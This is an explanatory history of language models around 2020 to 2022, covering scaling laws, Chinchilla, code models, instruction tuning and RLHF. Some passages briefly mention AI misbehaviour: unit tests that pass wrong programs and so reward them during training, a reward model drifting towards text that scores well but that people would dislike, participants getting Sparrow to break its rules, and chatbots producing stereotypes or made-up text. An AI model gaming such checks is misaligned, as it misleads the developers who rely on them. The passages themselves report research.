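PaLM beat the best earlier few-shot results on 28 of 29 English tasks, according to Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. It also did better at reasoning, though this was partly due to a new way of prompting. The examples in the prompt spelled out the intermediate steps of each solution, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. With eight such examples PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The previous record of 55% had required a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a calculator and a second model to check its answers. PaLM could also write computer code about as well as a specialised OpenAI model that had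 trained on 50 times as much Python. On 58 tasks from a large collection called BIG-bench, average scores kept rising steadily with the logarithm of model size. (Researchers later disputed whether individual abilities emerge suddenly.)

OPT and BLOOM were valuable mainly because outsiders could study them. Meta gave researchers access to the largest OPT model on request and released the smaller ones openly. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) found in *OPT* that the largest model roughly matched GPT-3 on most tasks. They also published the team's logbook. Hardware failures had forced the team to restart training manually at least 35 times in two months. BigScience, an open collaboration for which more than 1,200 people registered, trained BLOOM on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, using a French public supercomputer. Anyone could download the model.

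### Mixture of experts and the trillion-parameter models

The models with the most parameters in 2021 used a different kind of network, called a mixture of experts. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, the experts. A small trained component, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the one or two that score highest.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters that every token uses and 64 experts of 2 billion each, and the router picks two experts for each token. The model has 138 billion parameters in total, but only 14 billion are active at a time. It needs enough memory for all 138 billion, but does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 14 billion. So N in the formula 6ND must be the number of active parameters.

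In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus and Zoph (2021) simplified the routing so that each token went to a single expert, and scaled the design past a trillion parameters. Google's GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters but used about 97 billion of them for each token, so it did less arithmetic per token than GPT-3. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, also a mixture of experts, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3.

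These totals are a poor guide to how the models compared with dense ones. The trillion-parameter Switch Transformer had about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest T5, but the gain was a useful fourfold speedup in pretraining. A dense model of that size would have required far more compute and could have been expected to perform much better. Smith and colleagues thought it unclear whether sparse models used their parameters as efficiently as dense ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier studies to credit mixture of experts with roughly a twofold saving in compute.

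### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, returned to the question of how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best division in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss throughout. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they picked out the run with the lowest loss and noted its size and token count.
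2. They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. Very small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and very large ones because the budget ran out after too few tokens. Plotted against size, the losses formed a valley, and a fitted parabola located its lowest point.
3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

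L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best division follows from this formula with a little calculus. If one substitutes D = C/6N and sets the derivative with respect to N to zero, the result is

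αA / N^α = βB / D^β

At the optimum, a small percentage increase in parameters would reduce the loss as much as the same percentage increase in tokens, so N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of model size with compute, compared with the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had found. Parameters and training tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. A developer with ten times the compute should use roughly three times as many of each, instead of the five times the parameters and twice the tokens implied by the earlier exponent.

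In practice this became a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives N = √(C/120). For Gopher's training budget, which DeepMind put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the best size is about 69 billion parameters, a quarter of what Gopher had. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and more than 200 times Gopher's compute.

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same collection of text.

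| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) |
| Compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Chinchilla's compute budget was 17% larger than Gopher's under the simple formula. DeepMind counted the operations in more detail, got a higher figure for Gopher, and treated the two budgets as equal. Even 17% more compute would lower loss by less than 1% under Kaplan's compute law, so it can hardly explain these gaps. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters, on three of four common-sense tests.

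The comparison had some flaws. Chinchilla used a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and a slightly different tokenizer. Because it had trained on more text, it was also more likely to have seen some of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the results on pure text prediction. DeepMind had only these two large runs to compare. But Chinchilla's gains were broad, and with a quarter of the parameters, it cost about a quarter as much to run.

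### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

Part of the explanation is the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and the loss improves as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and included losses measured partway through. A model 10 billion tokens into a schedule of 130 billion still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than if the schedule had been planned to end there. The effect is largest for short runs, so at small budgets it makes large, briefly trained models look worse than they are. It fades at larger budgets, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it really does.

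The 2020 models were also small, many of them with fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly as models grow. According to later work cited by Gundlach and colleagues, another cause was that Kaplan and colleagues didn't count the parameters in the table that turns tokens into vectors. That table holds about a third of the parameters in the smallest GPT-2 but less than half a percent of GPT-3's. Leaving it out understates the size of small models much more than that of large ones, which again exaggerates how fast size should grow.

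Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP, where the predicted optimal model size was 4.7 billion parameters under the old rule and 2.9 billion under the new one. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

### The error in the third method

The third method contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. DeepMind had not published the data, so the Epoch team extracted 240 data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, converting each dot's position and colour into model size, compute and loss. The published formula did not fit these points well.

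They also noticed that the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, though DeepMind had used 20 and the other two methods supported 20. The published range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was far too narrow. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the Chinchilla researchers confirmed that the fitting program had caused the problem by averaging the errors instead of summing them. This made the errors so small that the program stopped before finding the best values. Rounding in the published numbers made the fit worse still.

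Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

This gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size and about 20 tokens per parameter, so the corrected third method agrees with the other two, which strengthens the main conclusion. The formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its limited size added about 0.05 to its loss, while its limited data added about 0.13. For Chinchilla, the two terms are about 0.08 each. The predicted loss falls from 2.00 for Gopher to 1.97 for Chinchilla, of which no model could remove 1.82.

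The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is not always 20. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that it is lower for higher-quality text. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that choices in training and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly. *Skaling* (2026) presented a newer formula that cut Chinchilla's prediction errors by half to two-thirds on several tests with one set of runs, though it was hardly better at the furthest extrapolations. Chinchilla's general advice has held up better than its exact equation, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that advice robust.

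Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, the new balance improved models as much as 3.7 times more compute would have. They assume that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which is uncertain.

Some developers reacted at once. BigScience was already training BLOOM and had planned a single pass through its 341 billion tokens. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the group added 25 billion tokens of repeated text because of the Chinchilla result, which still left the model at about two tokens per parameter. AI21 trained its next model, Jurassic-2, on 1.2 trillion tokens, four times as many as Jurassic-1, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index's *AI21 Labs* (2024). PaLM appeared only days after the Chinchilla paper, too late for Google to change the model's training. By the 20-token rule, Google should have used the same compute to train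 a model with about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens.

### The decline of the parameter count

Until 2022, parameter count was a reasonable shorthand for progress. Developers published it, and it was easy to compare. Because most large dense models had similar designs and amounts of training text, a higher count also meant more compute and usually a lower loss. Smith and colleagues charted rising model sizes near the start of their paper, and Google and BigScience both put the number in the titles of their papers. Chinchilla then made it clear that a smaller model could be better.

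Laboratories soon stopped publishing parameter counts. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, citing competition and safety, and its main competitors mostly did the same. A published count helps rivals estimate what a model costs to train and run, and it had probably also lost much of its advertising value.

The compute needed to run models further weakened the link between size and ability. Chinchilla's rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, without counting the compute used to run the model afterwards. A dense model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take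 30% more compute, but it would then use half as much for each token it processed. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained for this reason. Meta's 2023 LLaMA models are well-known examples. By July 2024 the best models were converging on GPT-4's level of ability while becoming smaller, faster and cheaper. In *Smaller, Cheaper, Faster, Sober*, Willison credits the writer Drew Breunig with spotting this pattern.

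Mixture-of-experts designs became common in frontier models, so a single parameter count no longer described a model's size. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, so neither figure is directly comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion.

In 2026 exact counts are available mainly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. For the leading closed models, outsiders mostly depend on leaks and estimates. In the best-known leak, the research firm SemiAnalysis put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture of experts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites the firm's figures for the training run, about 25,000 Nvidia A100 processors for 90 to 100 days. At a third of the processors' peak speed, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times GPT-3's compute.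 OpenAI has not confirmed these numbers.

Estimates for later models more often cover compute than parameters, and some are very rough. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. For the largest training run by Elon Musk's company xAI, the publication Transformer found estimates that differed by a factor of ten, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

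## Models trained on code, 2021 to 2022

GPT-3 could write very simple Python functions from a description, although OpenAI had not trained it to program. The web holds a vast amount of code, so OpenAI trained GPT models further on that code and called the result Codex. A version of Codex powers GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types.

### Codex and HumanEval

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described Codex models with up to 12 billion parameters. They collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They had 159 gigabytes left after removing files that looked machine-generated. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens.

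To test the models, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 problems, which they named HumanEval. They wrote new problems because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do. In one, the function should add the odd numbers in even positions of a list, so that 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12 (Python counts positions from zero). The model writes the rest of the function, and a program runs it on unit tests, which compare its output with the correct output for particular inputs. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and a solution has to pass all of them.

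Researchers had often used BLEU to score generated programs by their overlap with a reference solution. But programs that look different can do the same thing, and changing a single character can alter what a program does. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often got higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

They reported results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they generated n programs per problem (200 in their tests), counted the number c that passed, and computed

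pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes five programs and two pass. There are ten ways to pick two of the five, and three of these contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64, and is too low on average. The final score is the mean over all problems.

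| Model | Parameters | pass@1 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4 | 59.5 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 | 72.3 |

A 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 model solved no problems with one sample each, and GPT models about the size of GPT-Neo solved almost none even with 100 samples each. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were general models, but 8% of their training corpus was GitHub code, which probably explains most of their lead over GPT-3.

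The scores for 100 samples depend on having a way to pick out the right program, and someone using Copilot usually has no tests for this. Chen and colleagues trained a further version, Codex-S, on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose among 100. When they instead chose the program whose tokens had the highest average log probability, it solved 44.5%.

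Codex was poor at following longer instructions. Chen and colleagues built problems by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and then deleting every third character. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. Codex also wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt asked for correct code, and the drop in quality was greater in larger models. This is expected of a text predictor, since buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code.

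### AlphaCode

DeepMind tried much harder problems from programming contests. Contestants on the website Codeforces read several paragraphs of description, devise an algorithm and submit a program, which the site runs on hidden tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, pretrained models with up to 41 billion parameters on 715 gigabytes of code, then fine-tuned them on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. For a new problem, AlphaCode worked as follows:

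1. The model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the prompt included randomly chosen topic tags and difficulty ratings.
2. The system ran each program on the example tests in the problem description and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of the programs, but could still leave thousands. For about a tenth of the problems, nothing passed.
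3. A second model invented new test inputs. The system ran the surviving programs on these and grouped together the ones that gave the same outputs. The inputs didn't need known answers, or even to be valid, because they only had to show which programs behaved alike.
4. The system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Wrong programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to agree, so the largest groups were the best bets.

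Li and colleagues simulated entering AlphaCode in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it finished in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of people who had competed in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggest the second figure is better because strong programmers enter more contests. According to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), the founder of Codeforces compared AlphaCode to a promising new competitor.

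Much of this depended on the number of samples. On a separate set of problems, the best system solved 21.0% with a thousand samples per problem and 34.2% with a million. Each tenfold increase added between two and six percentage points, so further gains soon required a great deal of computation. Larger models gained more from extra samples.

Li and colleagues also tested how pretraining data affected a model with about a billion parameters. With 100,000 samples per problem, the model solved 21.5% of problems after pretraining on code in twelve languages, 21.2% after pretraining on mostly ordinary text with some code, and 10.5% without pretraining. With 1,000 samples, the code corpus had a clearer lead, 12.4% to 9.7%. Training on text evidently helped with programming. Researchers found it harder to establish whether training on code helps with anything besides programming.

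### Why code got the credit for GPT-3.5

OpenAI's later Codex model, code-davinci-002, solved 47.0% of HumanEval with one sample and 92.1% with 100 samples, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023). It was also very good with ordinary language. OpenAI tuned it to follow instructions, creating text-davinci-002, then improved that model to create text-davinci-003 and a version for chat. These models belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, from which ChatGPT came. Outsiders learned the series' name only when OpenAI published an index of its models. Until then, most had thought text-davinci-002 was another GPT-3 model. According to the index, as quoted in *GPT 3.5*, the series was trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

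The GPT-3.5 models were built on a code model and were much better than the original GPT-3 at reasoning through a problem in steps. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) connected the two in a widely read essay, *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, published days after ChatGPT's release. They suggested that training on code was at least partly responsible for chain-of-thought reasoning and for the ability to keep track of things over long passages. A newsletter summary by Liang (2022), in *Last Week in AI #198*, shortened this to "Language models learn to reason from code". The idea is plausible, and *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual reasons, which are that code is logically consistent, built from smaller parts and less ambiguous than ordinary language.

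But OpenAI changed several things at once. GPT-3.5 had also trained on newer text, and according to *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, code-davinci-002 was very probably not built on the original GPT-3. Comparing the two model series therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from code.

### Experiments that vary the share of code

An early experiment seemed to support the idea. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with a text-only model of the same size. The model trained on code was more accurate on analogies (36.1% against 32.2%) and legal questions (28.7% against 27.0%), but hardly differed on science. It also scored higher on a logic test, with 40.9% against 36.4%. Those figures fit a test of only 22 questions, in which case the gain was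 a single question. A larger flaw was that the model trained on code had about 42 billion tokens of training data and the other had about 26.5 billion, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) pointed out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*

In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. The average score on 11 reasoning tests, mostly of common sense and reading, peaked at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher than with no code. This is a relative change, equal to less than two points on scores of around 50. Knowledge of facts fell by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75% code. With only code, reasoning fell by 18% and knowledge by 86%.

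Changing the order of training produced larger gains. Each of these models trained on 400 billion tokens and then went through a "cooldown", a short final stage on high-quality data, a fifth of which was code. The scores are percentages before and after the cooldown.

| Main training | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
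| Half code throughout | 51.8 | 53.2 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 53.0 | 54.9 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| All code, then mostly text | 53.3 | 52.1 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

Aryabumi and colleagues' main result is an 8.2% improvement in reasoning from training on code, based on scores of 49.0 and 53.0 before the cooldown. After the cooldown, the best model with code leads the text-only model by only 0.8 points, and the other two models with code fall behind it. One explanation is that a little code at the end of training provides most of the benefit. In a separate test, a cooldown without code did not improve reasoning at all. Either way, the case for a large share of code throughout training is much weaker than it appears from the 8.2% figure.

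*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and put the best share of code for language reasoning at a similar 15 to 25%. Those models differ in many ways besides their share of code.

Averages like these hide opposite effects on different tasks. Petty and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters, repeating every run with five random seeds. In one set of runs they replaced some of the text with code, and in another they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added code. Code made the models better at turning English sentences into logical formulas and at multi-digit arithmetic. When code replaced text, arithmetic accuracy peaked at 40 to 50% code. Code made the models worse at rewriting sentences in the passive voice, working out what a speaker implied and general knowledge. These losses appeared even when the models had as much text as before, so a shortage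 of text can't fully explain them. When code replaced text, more code made results on multiple-choice tasks more uneven and raised the best ones, but the change in the average was not statistically significant.

The relationship between code and common sense also depends on the test. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training mixtures with 25, 35 and 45% code. In models with a billion parameters, more code was associated with lower scores on two tests of everyday physical situations (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and, less consistently, with higher scores on a test of social situations (0.51). These correlations show how consistent the trends are, not how large, and the paper cautions that results from small models may not carry over to bigger ones.

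The newest experiment found that training on standalone programs lowered scores in mathematics, where code might be expected to help most. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from pages that mix code with explanation. They then replaced only the programs with other data. Including the programs lowered the average mathematics score by 14.4% in relative terms. Scores on easy word problems barely changed, while scores on the competition problems in the MATH test fell by 23%.

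The effect was smaller in most of their other models. In four further pairs, programs lowered the mathematics average by 1.3 to 5.0 points. Scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, fell in all four. Scores on OlympiadBench, another hard test, had fallen by 47% in the main comparison but rose in all four of these pairs. The evidence that standalone code harms difficult mathematics is therefore mixed, though there is stronger evidence that it does not help much.

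Zhao and colleagues think earlier researchers saw gains because they counted mixed pages as code. To test whether structure was what mattered, they trained a simple classifier to tell code from prose and ran it on their mathematical texts. It selected solutions written in explicit, indented steps. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematical text with these solutions raised the mathematics average by 17.6%, but programming scores fell by about 1% and scores on easy word problems fell by 6%.

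These results don't rule out the original claim about GPT-3.5, because the models tested were far smaller than GPT-3 and probably too weak to show much chain-of-thought reasoning. But the measured gains in general reasoning are a few points at best, so code alone is unlikely to account for the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. Petty and colleagues found a larger gain on a narrower task. On the harder cases in one test of turning sentences into logical formulas, their trend line rose by about 15 points between no code and all code. Developers still had good reason to include more code, since programming ability rose steeply with the share of code in every experiment that tested it. Code made up 4.5% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to Aryabumi and colleagues.

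### Tasks that a program can check

Researchers could also easily check whether a model's code was right, and Chen and colleagues had used this to train Codex-S. They took 10,000 problems from contest and interview-practice websites. For about 40,000 more, they ran the test suites of open-source projects and recorded each function's inputs and outputs, which then served as unit tests. Codex attempted every problem 100 times, and they dropped the ones it never solved as too hard or too vague. This extra training produced the gain from 28.8% to 37.7% on HumanEval.

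An incorrect program can pass a problem's tests if they don't catch its errors. Li and colleagues inspected solutions to 50 HumanEval problems that one of their models had apparently solved, and found that 30% were wrong. In their own contest data, the figure was at first 62%. They generated more tests by altering existing inputs, keeping an altered input only if 30 correct human programs all gave the same output. They also dropped problems that had too few tests. These changes cut the figure to 4%, although many of the accepted programs were still too slow for a real contest.

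A check that passes wrong programs is a bigger problem when a model trains on the result, because training then rewards those programs. Developers later trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which depends on such automatic checks, and coding agents run tests on their own work as they go.

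## From dialogue research to ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so users had to write a request as the start of a document that the answer would complete. Between 2020 and 2022, some researchers built chatbots for open-ended conversation, while others trained general models to follow written instructions. OpenAI combined the two approaches in ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022.

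### Chatbots before ChatGPT

| System | Developer | Published | Parameters (billions) | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 | None |
| BlenderBot | Facebook | April 2020 | 9.4 | Model and code to download |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 137 | Model not released |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta (formerly Facebook) | August 2022 | 175 | Free demo for adults in the US |
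| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | 70 | None |
| Galactica | Meta | November 2022 | 120 | Free demo, withdrawn after three days |

Google trained Meena only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They needed the second question because even a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. The average of the two scores was 79% for Meena and 86% for people. Versions of Meena with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted the next token better, also scored higher, so Adiwardana and colleagues thought that better prediction might be enough to reach the human score.

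Facebook wanted BlenderBot to be engaging. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, pretrained it on Reddit discussions and fine-tuned it on conversations that displayed personality, knowledge and empathy. People who compared its conversations with Meena's found BlenderBot more engaging 75% of the time. These judgments depended heavily on the length of the replies, which the developers could change with a simple setting. Roller and colleagues acknowledged that BlenderBot repeated itself and lacked detailed knowledge when questioned closely. Anyone could download it, but it was hardly a consumer product. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022), a smaller version running on the researchers' own computer took about 30 seconds to produce each reply.

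Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, had about 50 times as many parameters as Meena. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, judged it on quality, safety and groundedness, which is the share of its claims about the world that authoritative sources support. Increasing the model's size alone improved quality but did much less for safety and groundedness, so the group also fine-tuned LaMDA on crowd workers' ratings and trained it to look things up. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, discarded those it classified as unsafe, checked claims against outside sources and chose the best remaining reply. These changes improved every score, but safety and groundedness stayed below human levels.

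Those shortcomings may have been one reason Google kept LaMDA to itself. DeepMind had a similar reason not to release Sparrow, a version of Chinchilla that could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. They showed each participant one rule and asked them to get Sparrow to break it. Other participants picked the best of several replies. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that people would prefer and that followed the rules. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule still succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow cited evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules would need to be expanded substantially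 before real-world use.

Meta took the opposite view and put its chatbots online. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that a model has to learn from the public because paid crowd workers do not talk to a chatbot as ordinary users do. They built BlenderBot 3 on OPT, Meta's equivalent of GPT-3, and added web search and a long-term memory. In their tests, crowd workers rated 65% of its responses as good, compared with 43% for OPT with examples in the prompt. Within days of the launch, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the chatbot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Meta AI (2022) replied that users had flagged only 0.11% of 260,000 messages (nearly 300) as inappropriate.

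Meta built Galactica for science rather than chat, and trained it on material that included 48 million papers. It did well on technical benchmarks, and *Galactica* (2022) reports that it solved 20.4% of the problems in the MATH test, against 8.8% for the much larger PaLM. But it also wrote false and sometimes offensive text in the style of a scientific article, and Meta withdrew the demo on 17 November after an outcry. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, later said that people had expected a product for writing papers, when it was only a research project. She also said that Galactica made things up less often than other models, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).

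### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning requires many instructions paired with good responses, which researchers could easily make from existing labelled datasets. For example, a collection of film reviews labelled 1 or 0 becomes a set of prompts that each give a review and ask whether the writer liked the film, with "yes" or "no" as the response. Researchers hoped that a model trained on enough tasks would learn to follow instructions in general, including those for tasks it had never seen.

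Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested this with FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model trained on more than 60 datasets. They evaluated it on types of task it had not been trained on. When neither model had examples in its prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On six, FLAN beat GPT-3 by a wide margin even when GPT-3 was given examples. Control experiments showed that the gains depended on the number of datasets, the size of the model and the use of instructions in ordinary language.

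The BigScience collaboration reached a similar result with T0, for which volunteers wrote several differently worded prompts for each dataset. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0 often did better than models many times its size. The largest of these had 16 times as many parameters as T0, according to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023).

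Both projects inherited the limits of their datasets. Academic tasks usually have one short correct answer, because such answers are easy to score. But about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for stories, ideas and other open-ended text, while only about 18% involved classification or question answering. A request for a story has no single correct answer to imitate, but people can usually say which of two stories they prefer.

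### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such preferences as the training signal. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, then used it to train models to summarise text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3 across a wide range of requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers. The training had three steps.

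1. Demonstrations. The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the group fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This is ordinary instruction tuning, with responses written by people for the purpose.

2. Ranked comparisons and a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses written by models. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs in which one response is better than the other. The group used these pairs to train a second network with 6 billion parameters, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and produces a single number, r. For one prompt x, its loss is

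loss = −(1/P) × Σ ln σ(r(x, better response) − r(x, worse response))

P is the number of pairs, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in reward into a probability. If the reward model gives the better response 2.0 and the worse one 0.5, the predicted probability that a contractor would choose the better response is 82%, and the loss for the pair is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.70. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of the others.

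3. Reinforcement learning. The model from the first step wrote responses to about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human judged these responses. For a response y, the quantity to maximise was

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model now assigns to the response, π₀(y | x) is the probability it assigned before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response 100 times more probable, the penalty is β × ln 100, or about 4.6β.

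The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It learned from a limited range of responses, and its scores are less reliable for text unlike them. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange text that scores well but that people would dislike.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they chose it 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. Imitating demonstrations produced part of this gain, and reinforcement learning added more. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

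The preference for the small model shows how badly GPT-3 handled direct requests, not that the small model knew more or reasoned better. The result also depends on who was judging. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the contractors' instructions, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But a separate group that had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the first group's tastes. InstructGPT also kept its lead on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

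OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets for comparison. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions did slightly worse than the model trained only to imitate demonstrations, which supports the view that academic tasks were too narrow.

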